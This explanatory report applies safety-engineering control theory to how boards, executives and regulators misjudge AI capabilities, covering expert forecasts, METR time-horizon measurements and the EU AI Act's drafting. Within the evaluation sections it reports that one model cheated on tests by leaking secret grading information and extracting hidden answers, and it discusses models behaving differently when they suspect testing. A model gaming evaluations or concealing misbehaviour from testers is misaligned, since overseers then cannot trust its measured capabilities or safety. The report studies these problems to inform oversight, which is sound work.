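# Flawed beliefs about AI capabilities among boards, executives and regulators

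## What a process model is and how a wrong one causes accidents

Legislators, government agencies, company boards and executives make decisions about artificial intelligence, and every such decision rests on some picture of what AI systems can do. A law that applies only to models above a certain size rests on the idea that smaller ones pose less danger. A board that approves a release relies on what the staff who tested the model told it. Between 2021 and 2026 several of these pictures turned out to be wrong. Some overseers underrated AI systems, and others credited them with abilities they lacked. ("Overseer" here means a board, an executive, a legislature or an agency that tries to keep the development or use of AI within safe limits.)

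Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a theory in safety engineering of how errors of this kind lead to harm. She designed it with aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants in mind and named it STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older theories explain an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, and the tank bursts. This approach works for tanks but works badly for a case in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) in which nothing had broken. A Navy pilot on a ferry flight aimed at the aircraft ahead and fired a dummy missile, following the test plan. An antenna stood in the dummy's way, so the weapons software launched a live missile from a better position, as its designers had intended for such cases.

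*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) treats safety as a matter of control. People and machines try to keep a process within limits, and accidents happen when their control is inadequate. Each of these controllers acts on an internal picture of the process, which Leveson calls a process model. When that model no longer matches the process, a controller can follow every rule and still do something dangerous.

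Two methods apply the theory. Engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) during design to find dangerous situations before they lead to an accident. After an accident, investigators use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to work out why the controls did not prevent it.

### The control loop

The basic unit of the theory is a loop with four elements. A *controller* is any person, body or machine that acts to keep a process within safe limits. It issues *control actions* to the *controlled process* and receives *feedback* about the state of that process. In air traffic control, for example, controllers issue clearances to direct the movement of aircraft, and learn from radar and radio where the aircraft are. Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly enough to cover regulation, insurance, courts and company culture. They also warn that control does not imply obedience.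 A pilot may disregard an instruction, sometimes for good reason, and the analysis has to allow for that.

Leveson gives four conditions that anyone who wants to control a process must meet:

- **A goal.** A thermostat has a temperature to hold. In STAMP the goals are safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft.
- **The power to act.** The thermostat must be able to switch the heating on.
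- **A model of the process.** It must hold some value for the room's present temperature and some rule for how heating changes it.
- **The means to observe.** A sensor must keep that value up to date.

A controller that meets three of these conditions can still cause harm if it lacks the fourth. For example, an agency with ample powers and a clear mandate but no information about the companies it regulates is like a thermostat with a broken sensor.

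In Leveson's account, a process model contains the relationships that should hold among the system's variables, the current values of those variables, and the ways the process can change from one state to another. A thermostat's model needs only one or two variables, while air traffic control requires a great many. In a machine the model is a set of stored values and rules, and in a person it is a set of beliefs, which psychologists call a mental model. Leveson and Thomas give analysts a broader list of beliefs to examine, which covers the process's present and past states, what it can do, what it will do next, and what other controllers are doing. For AI, the beliefs that matter most are those about what a system can do and what it will do next.

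### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent in December 1999. The probable cause illustrates each part of the loop.

1. The lander slowed itself with the atmosphere, then a parachute, then descent engines. Its software had to cut the engines the moment it touched the ground, because engines that kept running could damage it.
2. A magnetic sensor in each of the three legs supplied the feedback that triggered the cut-off.
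3. For this decision the software's process model came down to one variable: landed, or not landed.
4. The legs unfolded while the craft was still in the air, and the movement made the sensors give off false signals. Engineers knew to expect this noise, but nobody had written it into the software requirements.
5. The software was already reading the sensors at that point. Leveson and Thomas suggest that the omission may go back to this: the plan did not have the software running so early, but the programmers started it ahead of time to spread the load on the processor.
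6. The variable switched to "landed" about 40 metres up, and the software cut the engines.

The craft would then have hit the surface at 22 metres per second, about 50 miles per hour, according to Spaceflight Now. On this account, the sensors and the software both did what their designs allowed, and the fault was that the software's single variable could not represent a leg signal from a lander still in flight.

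The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran the mission for NASA, and its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) describes the evidence for this cause as compelling. But the craft sent back no flight data that could confirm it, according to SpaceNews' *TESTIMONY BEFORE THE HOUSE SCIENCE COMMITTEE*, and the board that investigated the loss could not rule out alternatives such as an unsurvivable landing site or a parachute that came down on the lander.

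The engineers on the ground also had a process model, and the way theirs could go wrong is closer to the situation of a board or regulator. Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, ran a full-scale test of the landing gear before launch. A design problem had left the touchdown sensors wired wrongly, so they produced no signals when the legs deployed. Spaceflight Now quotes Thomas Young, who led a review of NASA's Mars programme, as saying that the tests should have exposed the false signals. Anyone who relied on the test would have concluded that deploying the legs caused no false signals, although the test could not have detected them.

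### Unsafe control actions, and how the model goes wrong

An unsafe control action leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. A hazard is a system state that can lead to losses. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action and claim that the list is provably complete. Their running example is an airliner's automatic brake. The right-hand column below adds an invented counterpart for an overseer of AI.

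| Kind | Automatic brake | Overseer of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not act | No braking after landing | No rule covers an ability that models already have |
| The controller acts, and the action is harmful | Braking during a normal take-off | A ban removes a tool that defenders depend on |
| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | A duty to test takes effect after the release |
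| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | An agency lifts a restriction before the safety fix is ready |

Leveson and Thomas insist that the analyst describe an unsafe control action by the actual conditions ("brakes during take-off") and leave the controller's belief ("thinks it is landing") for the next step, which identifies causes. This is useful for institutions because an analyst can then judge whether a law left a dangerous gap without first settling what its drafters believed.

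A wrong process model is only one possible cause of an accident. The controller may also break down, follow a bad decision rule, or pass on a bad instruction from a controller above it. Even a good instruction may never reach the process or may not affect it.

When the process model is at fault, Leveson and Thomas trace the flaw to feedback. The design may not provide the feedback the controller needs. The feedback may arrive late, as when a filter delays the wheel-speed reading on a landing aircraft, or it may never arrive. It may be false, like the signals from the lander's legs. Or it may be correct, but the controller misreads or ignores it. Their example of a misreading is again the brake. During anti-skid operation, the wheels can stop turning for an instant. The sensor accurately reports zero speed, but the brake unit takes this to mean that the aircraft has stopped, so it stops braking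 while the aircraft is still rolling.

Leveson adds that a model can become wrong without a faulty signal, because circumstances can change after its designers write it. Manufacturers of heart pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults who lay still in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later implanted pacemakers in children, and the safety analysis no longer described the patients. Leveson proposes recording the assumptions so that people can revisit them, and she developed this idea into a monitoring programme in *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program*.

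### From machines to institutions

Leveson holds that controllers need a process model at every level of an organisation. The manager of an oil refinery needs to know the state of its safety equipment and how well the workforce is trained. The chief executive of the parent company knows much less about any one refinery but needs a broader view of all of them. Regulators and legislatures are higher still. In her general diagram of a regulated American industry, Congress sits at the top and receives feedback through government reports, hearings and open meetings, accidents, and lobbying. Lobbying belongs there because lawmakers do learn from it, but lobbyists have a stake in what the lawmakers decide.

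Higher levels also work more slowly. Leveson notes that standards can take years to write or revise, so they may lag behind current technology. While they lag, she suggests leaving more of the control to lower levels, which get their information sooner. In AI the lower level is usually the company that built the model, so getting faster feedback means depending on an interested party.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to AI. They modelled a generic frontier developer, a company that builds some of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In their scenario, the company lets an AI agent write and run code on internal systems, and they examine how staff might lose the ability to audit, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time. They identify eight hazards, including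 H-4: "Safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed ..."

Two constraints follow from it in the main text. Safeguards and oversight must at all times match or exceed what the deployed model can do and how independently it can act. If the model nonetheless gets ahead of them, the company must detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or confine the model to what the existing ones can cover. (An appendix adds a third constraint for the case in which losses have already occurred: halt the model, audit what it did, and do not restart it until the safeguards have passed a fresh validation.)

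H-4 refers to a model's actual capabilities, but staff can only compare safeguards with an estimate of those capabilities, which is part of a process model. The hazard can therefore be present while everyone in the company sincerely reports that the safeguards are adequate. Carlucci and colleagues describe one easy way for this to happen. The company upgrades the model, its behaviour changes overnight, and the monitors keep the settings that suited the old model.

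Carlucci and colleagues worked from published safety frameworks, risk reports and legislation, which describe monitoring and access controls in detail. Where these documents gave a figure for the delay between the end of an agent's session and human review, it was around 30 minutes. They contain much less detail about the upper levels. They mention an authority to pause or restrict a model without naming who holds it, although the second constraint depends on somebody being able to do so. They also specify no feedback channel for the executive who decides how far to scale up. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have such arrangements and not publish them. The researchers could not confirm that any of their hazards occurs in practice or rank them by likelihood, because that would take operating data which only the developers have. They also used a language model to generate candidate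 accident scenarios, and they ask readers not to treat the results as a full list.

Their analysis stops at the company's boundary. H-4 can be extended above the company by replacing "safeguards" with a statute, a licence condition or an export control. The hazard is then that the controls in force do not match what AI systems can do. This extension is not in their analysis, but it uses the same loop, with a slower controller and a longer feedback path.

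### Four errors in a regulator's process model

In an invented example, an agency oversees AI models that write software. Its decision rule requires a developer to pay for an outside test before release once a model can finish, without help, programming tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours. The agency believes that the best model today can finish two-hour tasks and that this length doubles every twelve months. Each row of the table makes one part of the agency's process model wrong and leaves the rest correct.

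| Error | Variable | Believed | Actual | Decision on the belief | Decision on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Longest task today | 2 hours | 8 hours | No outside test | Outside test before the next release |
| Missing variable | Effect of tools that customers attach after release | No entry | Task length four times as great | Assess the model alone | Assess it with tools, and require the outside test |
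| Wrong rate of change | Time for task length to double | 12 months | 4 months | Review the rule in two years | Review it within eight months |
| Misplaced confidence | Range that the evidence supports | 2 hours, near certain | 1 to 10 hours | Ask for nothing more | Commission a second measurement |

The four-way classification is new to this report and does not come from Leveson or the *STPA Handbook*, although the first three rows roughly follow Leveson's account of what a process model contains.

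A *wrong value* is the simplest error and the easiest to repair, because one good measurement corrects it. The error also does not grow in relative terms. If the true figure is 8 hours and the agency believes 2, but has the doubling time right, then two years later the true figure is 32 hours and the agency believes 8. On both dates its figure is too low by a factor of four, which puts it two years behind.

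A *wrong rate of change* produces an error that grows over time. If L is the task length today and T is the doubling time in months, the length after t months is L × 2^(t/T). The agency starts from a correct 2 hours and expects the length to reach 8 hours in 24 months, which assumes a doubling time of 12 months. If the true doubling time is 4 months, the model reaches 8 hours in 8 months and 128 hours by month 24. The agency has every present fact right on the day it signs the rule, so a check of those facts would find nothing to correct, but by the scheduled review at month 24 its estimate is too low by a factor of sixteen.

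A *missing variable* is harder to notice, because the feedback on everything the agency does track may be accurate. For example, its measurements of the model alone are correct every time. Carlucci and colleagues list a closely related scenario, in which a controller receives accurate feedback about a property that is correlated with the one that matters but is not the same. More feedback of the same sort informs the agency better without making it safer. Someone needs to add the missing variable to the agency's process model, and that usually takes an accident, an outsider, or a demonstration that does not fit the process model.

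*Misplaced confidence* means that the agency trusts its evidence too much or too little. The figure of 2 hours may be right, but the agency treats a single test by a developer as conclusive and stops looking, so any other error in its model will last longer than it should. An agency may also trust a sound figure so little that it delays a measure it ought to take. Leveson makes a related point when she notes that controllers have only measured values, from which they must infer the true ones.

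All four errors can also involve overestimating what AI can do. If the two middle columns of the first row were swapped, the agency would impose costly tests on models that do not need them. Safety engineering can handle such cases because Leveson and Thomas count as a loss anything that the people concerned find unacceptable, including lost money, a failed mission and a damaged reputation. An investor who pays for an ability that does not exist has acted on a wrong process model, like a regulator who overlooks a real one.

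### The questions put to each case

The same questions apply to every case from here on:

1. What did the overseer believe about AI, and which of the four errors, if any, did the belief contain?
2. On whose word did the overseer believe it?
3. Why was the belief reasonable at the time?
4. What decision followed?
5. What corrected the belief, and was the new one more accurate?

The second question is which feedback channel the belief came through. It may be a company's own report, an outside test, a newspaper or a forecast, and each of these fails in a different way. Leveson writes that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

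The third question guards against hindsight, to which Leveson devotes a section of her chapter on CAST. Once investigators know the outcome, they notice the warnings more than the reassurances, and the people involved look foolish. Leveson wants accident analysis to explain why events and errors occurred instead of finding someone to punish, so investigators have to reconstruct what a person could see at the time, from what sources and under what pressures. Sometimes they will find that a belief was unreasonable even then, but they have to show this using only the evidence available when the decision was made.

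The last question has two halves because a correction can go too far. Carlucci and colleagues describe an accident scenario in which an earlier safety failure makes a controller shift its threshold sharply the other way, producing a new class of error. A shock may turn an underestimate into an overestimate, or correct a wrong value but not a wrong rate of change.

In many of these decisions, the overseer may instead have known well enough what AI could do and acted out of self-interest. An executive may have wanted the launch, a legislator the investment, or an agency the budget. The fault would then lie in the control loop's goal or decision rule, and better feedback would not fix it. Carlucci and colleagues describe a scenario in which the controller knows the safe action but faces personal or organisational consequences for taking it. The test for each case is therefore whether an overseer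 with the right belief would have acted differently.

Nobody can rerun a decision to see whether a false belief caused it, but some evidence helps. If the overseer changed course soon after the belief was corrected, while its interests stayed the same, the belief probably mattered. If it learned the truth and carried on, the belief was at most an excuse. It also suggests the belief mattered if another body with similar interests but better information chose differently at the same time. The inference stays uncertain, partly because the event that corrects an agency's belief often also draws press coverage, and the agency may be responding to the coverage. Interest can also shape the belief itself. A company that expects an unwelcome result may decline to commission the test, and its executives can then truthfully say they did not know. In that case the executives do hold a wrong process model,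 but the company's interest has kept them from correcting it.

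## Expert forecasts and capability tests, 2022–2026

An overseer who underrated AI in 2022 may have been careless, or may have believed what the best-informed people believed. Expert forecasts and capability tests help distinguish these cases by showing how well anyone could have known. Forecasters made numerical predictions of AI progress, which researchers later compared with events. Capability tests measure what a model can do around the time of its release.

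### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They answered 172 questions, and in 2025 the institute scored their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by then.

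Three of the AI questions were about how well language models would do on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). Another was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

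| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the IMO in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to something that then happens may not have made a mistake, since one in ten such events should happen. Four such events in a row are stronger evidence of a mistake, but the same rapid improvement in language models probably raised all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

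The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The participants also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as the machines actually did.

The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing one group over the other. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend, and even the median was no more accurate than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. It also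 found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about catastrophes by 2100, so an overseer cannot use the scores to decide whose long-term warnings to trust.

Forecasts for the gold medal became much more accurate as the date approached. In March 2025, the median forecast of fifteen people on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, was November 2025 for the question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*. A month earlier, the median for the site's *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was April 2026, and the middle half of the forecast ran from February 2025 to March 2028. These questions set stricter conditions than the tournament's, so neither date was clearly wrong. Just before the contest in July, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still considered a gold medal that year an open question.

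### What a time horizon measures

Since 2025, much of the argument about the speed of AI progress has relied on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR finds this length by fitting a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, h the 50% horizon, and b a number for how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, the probability of success is

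p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

At t = h, this gives a 50% chance of success. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^b has to equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b), which is always shorter. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder, and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Directors may therefore hear either "16 hours" or "3 hours" for the same model.

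The hours also measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and the model may work for a much shorter time. A 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can take over two days of somebody's job, since the tasks are mostly software problems with a clear test of success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review's remark that people often misread the chart because its measures are complicated.

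Growth also sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* described growth of about ten times a year, up from about three times a year before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

### The expert panel of 2025–2026

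The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures, superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

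The set had only 15 problems, though. When the panel answered, the best models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. The earlier models had solved different problems, three in total, and GPT-5.2 added two to that total. So the experts did underestimate progress, but a change of four problems on such a short test is weak evidence of how far off they were.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel also forecast the longest 80% horizon, as measured by METR, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure for Mythos Preview that was 18 minutes below the experts' median forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

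The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports when the panel expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert chose 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' medians imply about 1.2 doublings in the last eight months of 2026, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, and about the same growth over the following four years, from 3.4 to 8 hours. The two medians may come from different people, and some panellists may have expected progress to stall. Still, a regulator who planned on these figures would be assuming a sharp slowdown that had not begun.

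Forecasts ranged far more widely for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median year for the agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. These are forecasts of what the panel will agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier revised its report on the panel's first results after a critic showed that the institute had misreported a question framed in this indirect way.

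### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters expected too much. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, compared its figures for 2025 with events and concluded that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The result depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

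The scenario's errors also went in both directions. It forecast that AI would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It put OpenAI's annual revenue at $18 billion, and the company reached about $20 billion. In July 2026 the two authors added that newer data suggested progress at about 75% of the forecast pace.

Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had made a smaller error in the same direction. He had seen fairly compelling arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, perhaps reaching a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

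The AI 2027 group then had to correct its forecasts again. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the group's scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model had given such a speed-up a probability below 4%. The group revised its forecasts sharply and now expects AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

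The new forecast relies heavily on a report that outsiders cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, though METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

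In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI timelines, scored forecasts by several groups, along with his own from March 2025, against 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Overseers have good reason to discount what a chief executive says about the company's own product, but over this period heavy discounting would have made their estimates worse. Todd chose which forecasts to score, and a different selection could change the ranking.

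### Three results for one model

Even a finished model's capabilities can be hard to measure. In June 2026, METR's (2026) estimates of the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of more than twenty.

Sol's horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used for grading. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

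The last column shows the decision under a hypothetical regulation that requires extra security before release once a model's 50% horizon passes 40 hours, a full working week.

| Treatment of a cheating attempt | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Decision under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Release without extra security |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Extra security, on very weak evidence |
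| Success | Over 270 hours | None given | Extra security, and probably alarm |

Scoring cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. It may have been able to, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. A board that saw only this number would think the release routine, because it puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

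Scoring a stolen answer as a success assumes that stealing it takes the same ability as working it out. Breaking into a grading system is a skill that a security agency would want to know about, but it does not show that the model can do seven weeks of engineering. A board that relied on this number might halt a release or raise money because of an ability nobody had demonstrated.

Leaving out the attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative. Long tasks were already scarce. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but according to The Decoder, only five take 16 hours or more. With so little data on the longest tasks, the fitted curve can shift a long way, and the upper end of the interval corresponds to more than five years of full-time work. The sensible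 response to this result would be to commission another test.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise places the model below the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement, but treats it as High in cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk.

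OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR understood the review to cover only confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, and a regulator who did so would have placed too much confidence in it.

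### What tests leave out

Even without cheating, a test can fail to show everything a model can do, which researchers call under-elicitation. The tester may word the task badly, allow too few attempts or supply poor tools, or the model may refuse something that a determined user could persuade it to do. The score then shows the minimum the model can do, and an overseer who treats it as the maximum underrates the model. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of the model and a guide to setting up its Codex software, which presumably reduced the problem.

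Test conditions can greatly change a result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test of a newer OpenAI model on problems it had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Under that restriction its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, far below the many hours that leading models reach on METR's tasks when they can reason at length. The tasks also differ, so the restriction explains only part of the gap. The result was another surprise for forecasters, because an extrapolation from data up to April 2026 had put horizons of this kind above seven minutes by 2028 and at 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

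A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which is called evaluation awareness. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, describes training models to reason about rules against covert behaviour, such as hiding information or secretly breaking a rule. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions across 26 tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this belief itself reduced covert behaviour. The researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement. A board that read only the two rates could therefore have overestimated how much safer the model had become in ordinary use.

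METR also saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment. It still found the open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught this and other misbehaviour, and so might catch worse. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks testing before release cannot show whether such a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour, because telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

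Tests can exaggerate ability too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 23% of real internal research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. By this measure the 50% horizon was still below four hours months after METR had measured 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart and AI 2027 badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He attributes this partly to benchmark design, since tasks that a machine can mark are usually tidier than real work.

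That explains part of the gap, but OpenAI's figures depend on the kind of work as well as its length. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Results from METR's newer tests partly support Naam. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure." According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Even so, the length of tasks that models could complete kept growing exponentially.

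### What an overseer could have believed at each date

The evidence at the time supported the beliefs and ranges below. The growth figures for August 2025 and the date for late 2026 are calculated from the doubling times above.

| Date | Reasonable belief | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI will probably not win IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters) to 8.6% (experts) that it will |
| March 2025 | A public language model will win gold within about a year | Middle half of Metaculus forecasts: June 2025 to August 2026 |
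| August 2025 | Task length doubles every 4.5 to 7 months | 11-fold to 42-fold growth in two years |
| May 2026 | The best model completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Eight-hour tasks: from about October 2026 (four-month doubling) to 2030 (median expert) |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol is close to the best existing models | 50% horizon from 5 hours to no usable upper limit |
| November 2026 | AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic | Overall progress 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate |

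Overseers in 2022 who did not expect the progress of the next three years agreed with the best forecasters available. A law or business plan that depended on the forecast being right would have been harder to justify, since the experts themselves put the chance of AI winning an IMO gold at about one in twelve. By August 2025, overseers needed an argument to assume that growth would stop, because even the slowest measured rate implied an elevenfold increase in two years. They also needed one to expect AI to replace researchers within months.

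Overseers were slow to learn how far off the forecasts had been. The Forecasting Research Institute published its first scores in September 2025, three years after the tournament. Until then, anyone relying on the forecasts could have noticed the error only if somebody had the job of comparing them with each new test result.

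## ChatGPT and the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

The European Union took three years to write its AI Act, and many of the drafts are public, so readers can trace how lawmakers' picture of AI changed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, and the elected European Parliament then each wrote their own version, and the three bodies negotiated a final text in meetings called trilogues. The country holding the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months, is responsible for the Council's drafting.

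The Commission overlooked general-purpose models, but the Council had been drafting provisions on general-purpose AI for a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. This earlier work is missing from the common account, in which lawmakers had to add rules for such models in a hurry after the release.

### A law about uses

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems and few for the rest. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine or a medical device, that already needs an outside check before sale, or if it has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment and law enforcement.

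Both tests depend on the system's "intended purpose", the use that the provider (roughly, the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name) states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Commission took the idea from product-safety law, where it works well. The maker of a heart monitor, for example, knows what the device is for, and an inspector can check it against that purpose.

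A general-purpose model does not fit this scheme. Suppose a company releases a language model and describes it as a tool for generating text. Annex III does not list generating text, so the model is not high-risk, and the company's main duty is to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. An employer then uses the model to rank job applicants, which Annex III does list. But the employer did not develop the model, and the company that did never intended this use. If a software firm instead builds a recruitment product on the model, that firm becomes the provider and is responsible for training data it has never seen. In both cases, everyone can follow the law even though the only company able to test the model thoroughly has no duty to do so.

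The Commission had considered uses that a provider did not intend, and its proposal defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse". But the concept matters mainly for systems already classified as high-risk, so it could not bring a general-purpose model into that category.

The Commission also expected AI to change. It called its basic choices "future-proof" and gave itself the power to update the lists of techniques that count as AI and of high-risk uses. But it could add a use only within the eight existing areas, and the first criterion it had to consider was again the intended purpose. The Commission had allowed for new techniques and new uses, but not for a system that its maker sells without a particular use in mind.

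The belief was reasonable for most of the time the Commission was forming it. Most AI products then did one job, such as scoring loan applications or recognising faces. The requirements for high-risk systems grew out of ethics guidelines from 2019, which more than 350 organisations had tried out, and the Commission set out its policy options in a white paper in February 2020. A few months later, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many different tasks from written instructions. The Commission could have taken GPT-3 into account, but only by reopening a design it had largely settled.

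### The Council's drafts before ChatGPT

The Slovenian presidency noticed the problem within seven months. Its draft of 29 November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an Article 52a on systems that perform "generally applicable functions", such as answering questions, translating or recognising speech. The presidency reasoned that because such systems have no intended purpose, releasing one should not trigger any of the Act's requirements. The duties would fall on whoever gave the system a purpose, by using it for one or by building it into a product. A recital, which explains a law but imposes no duties, added that the original makers should cooperate "as appropriate".

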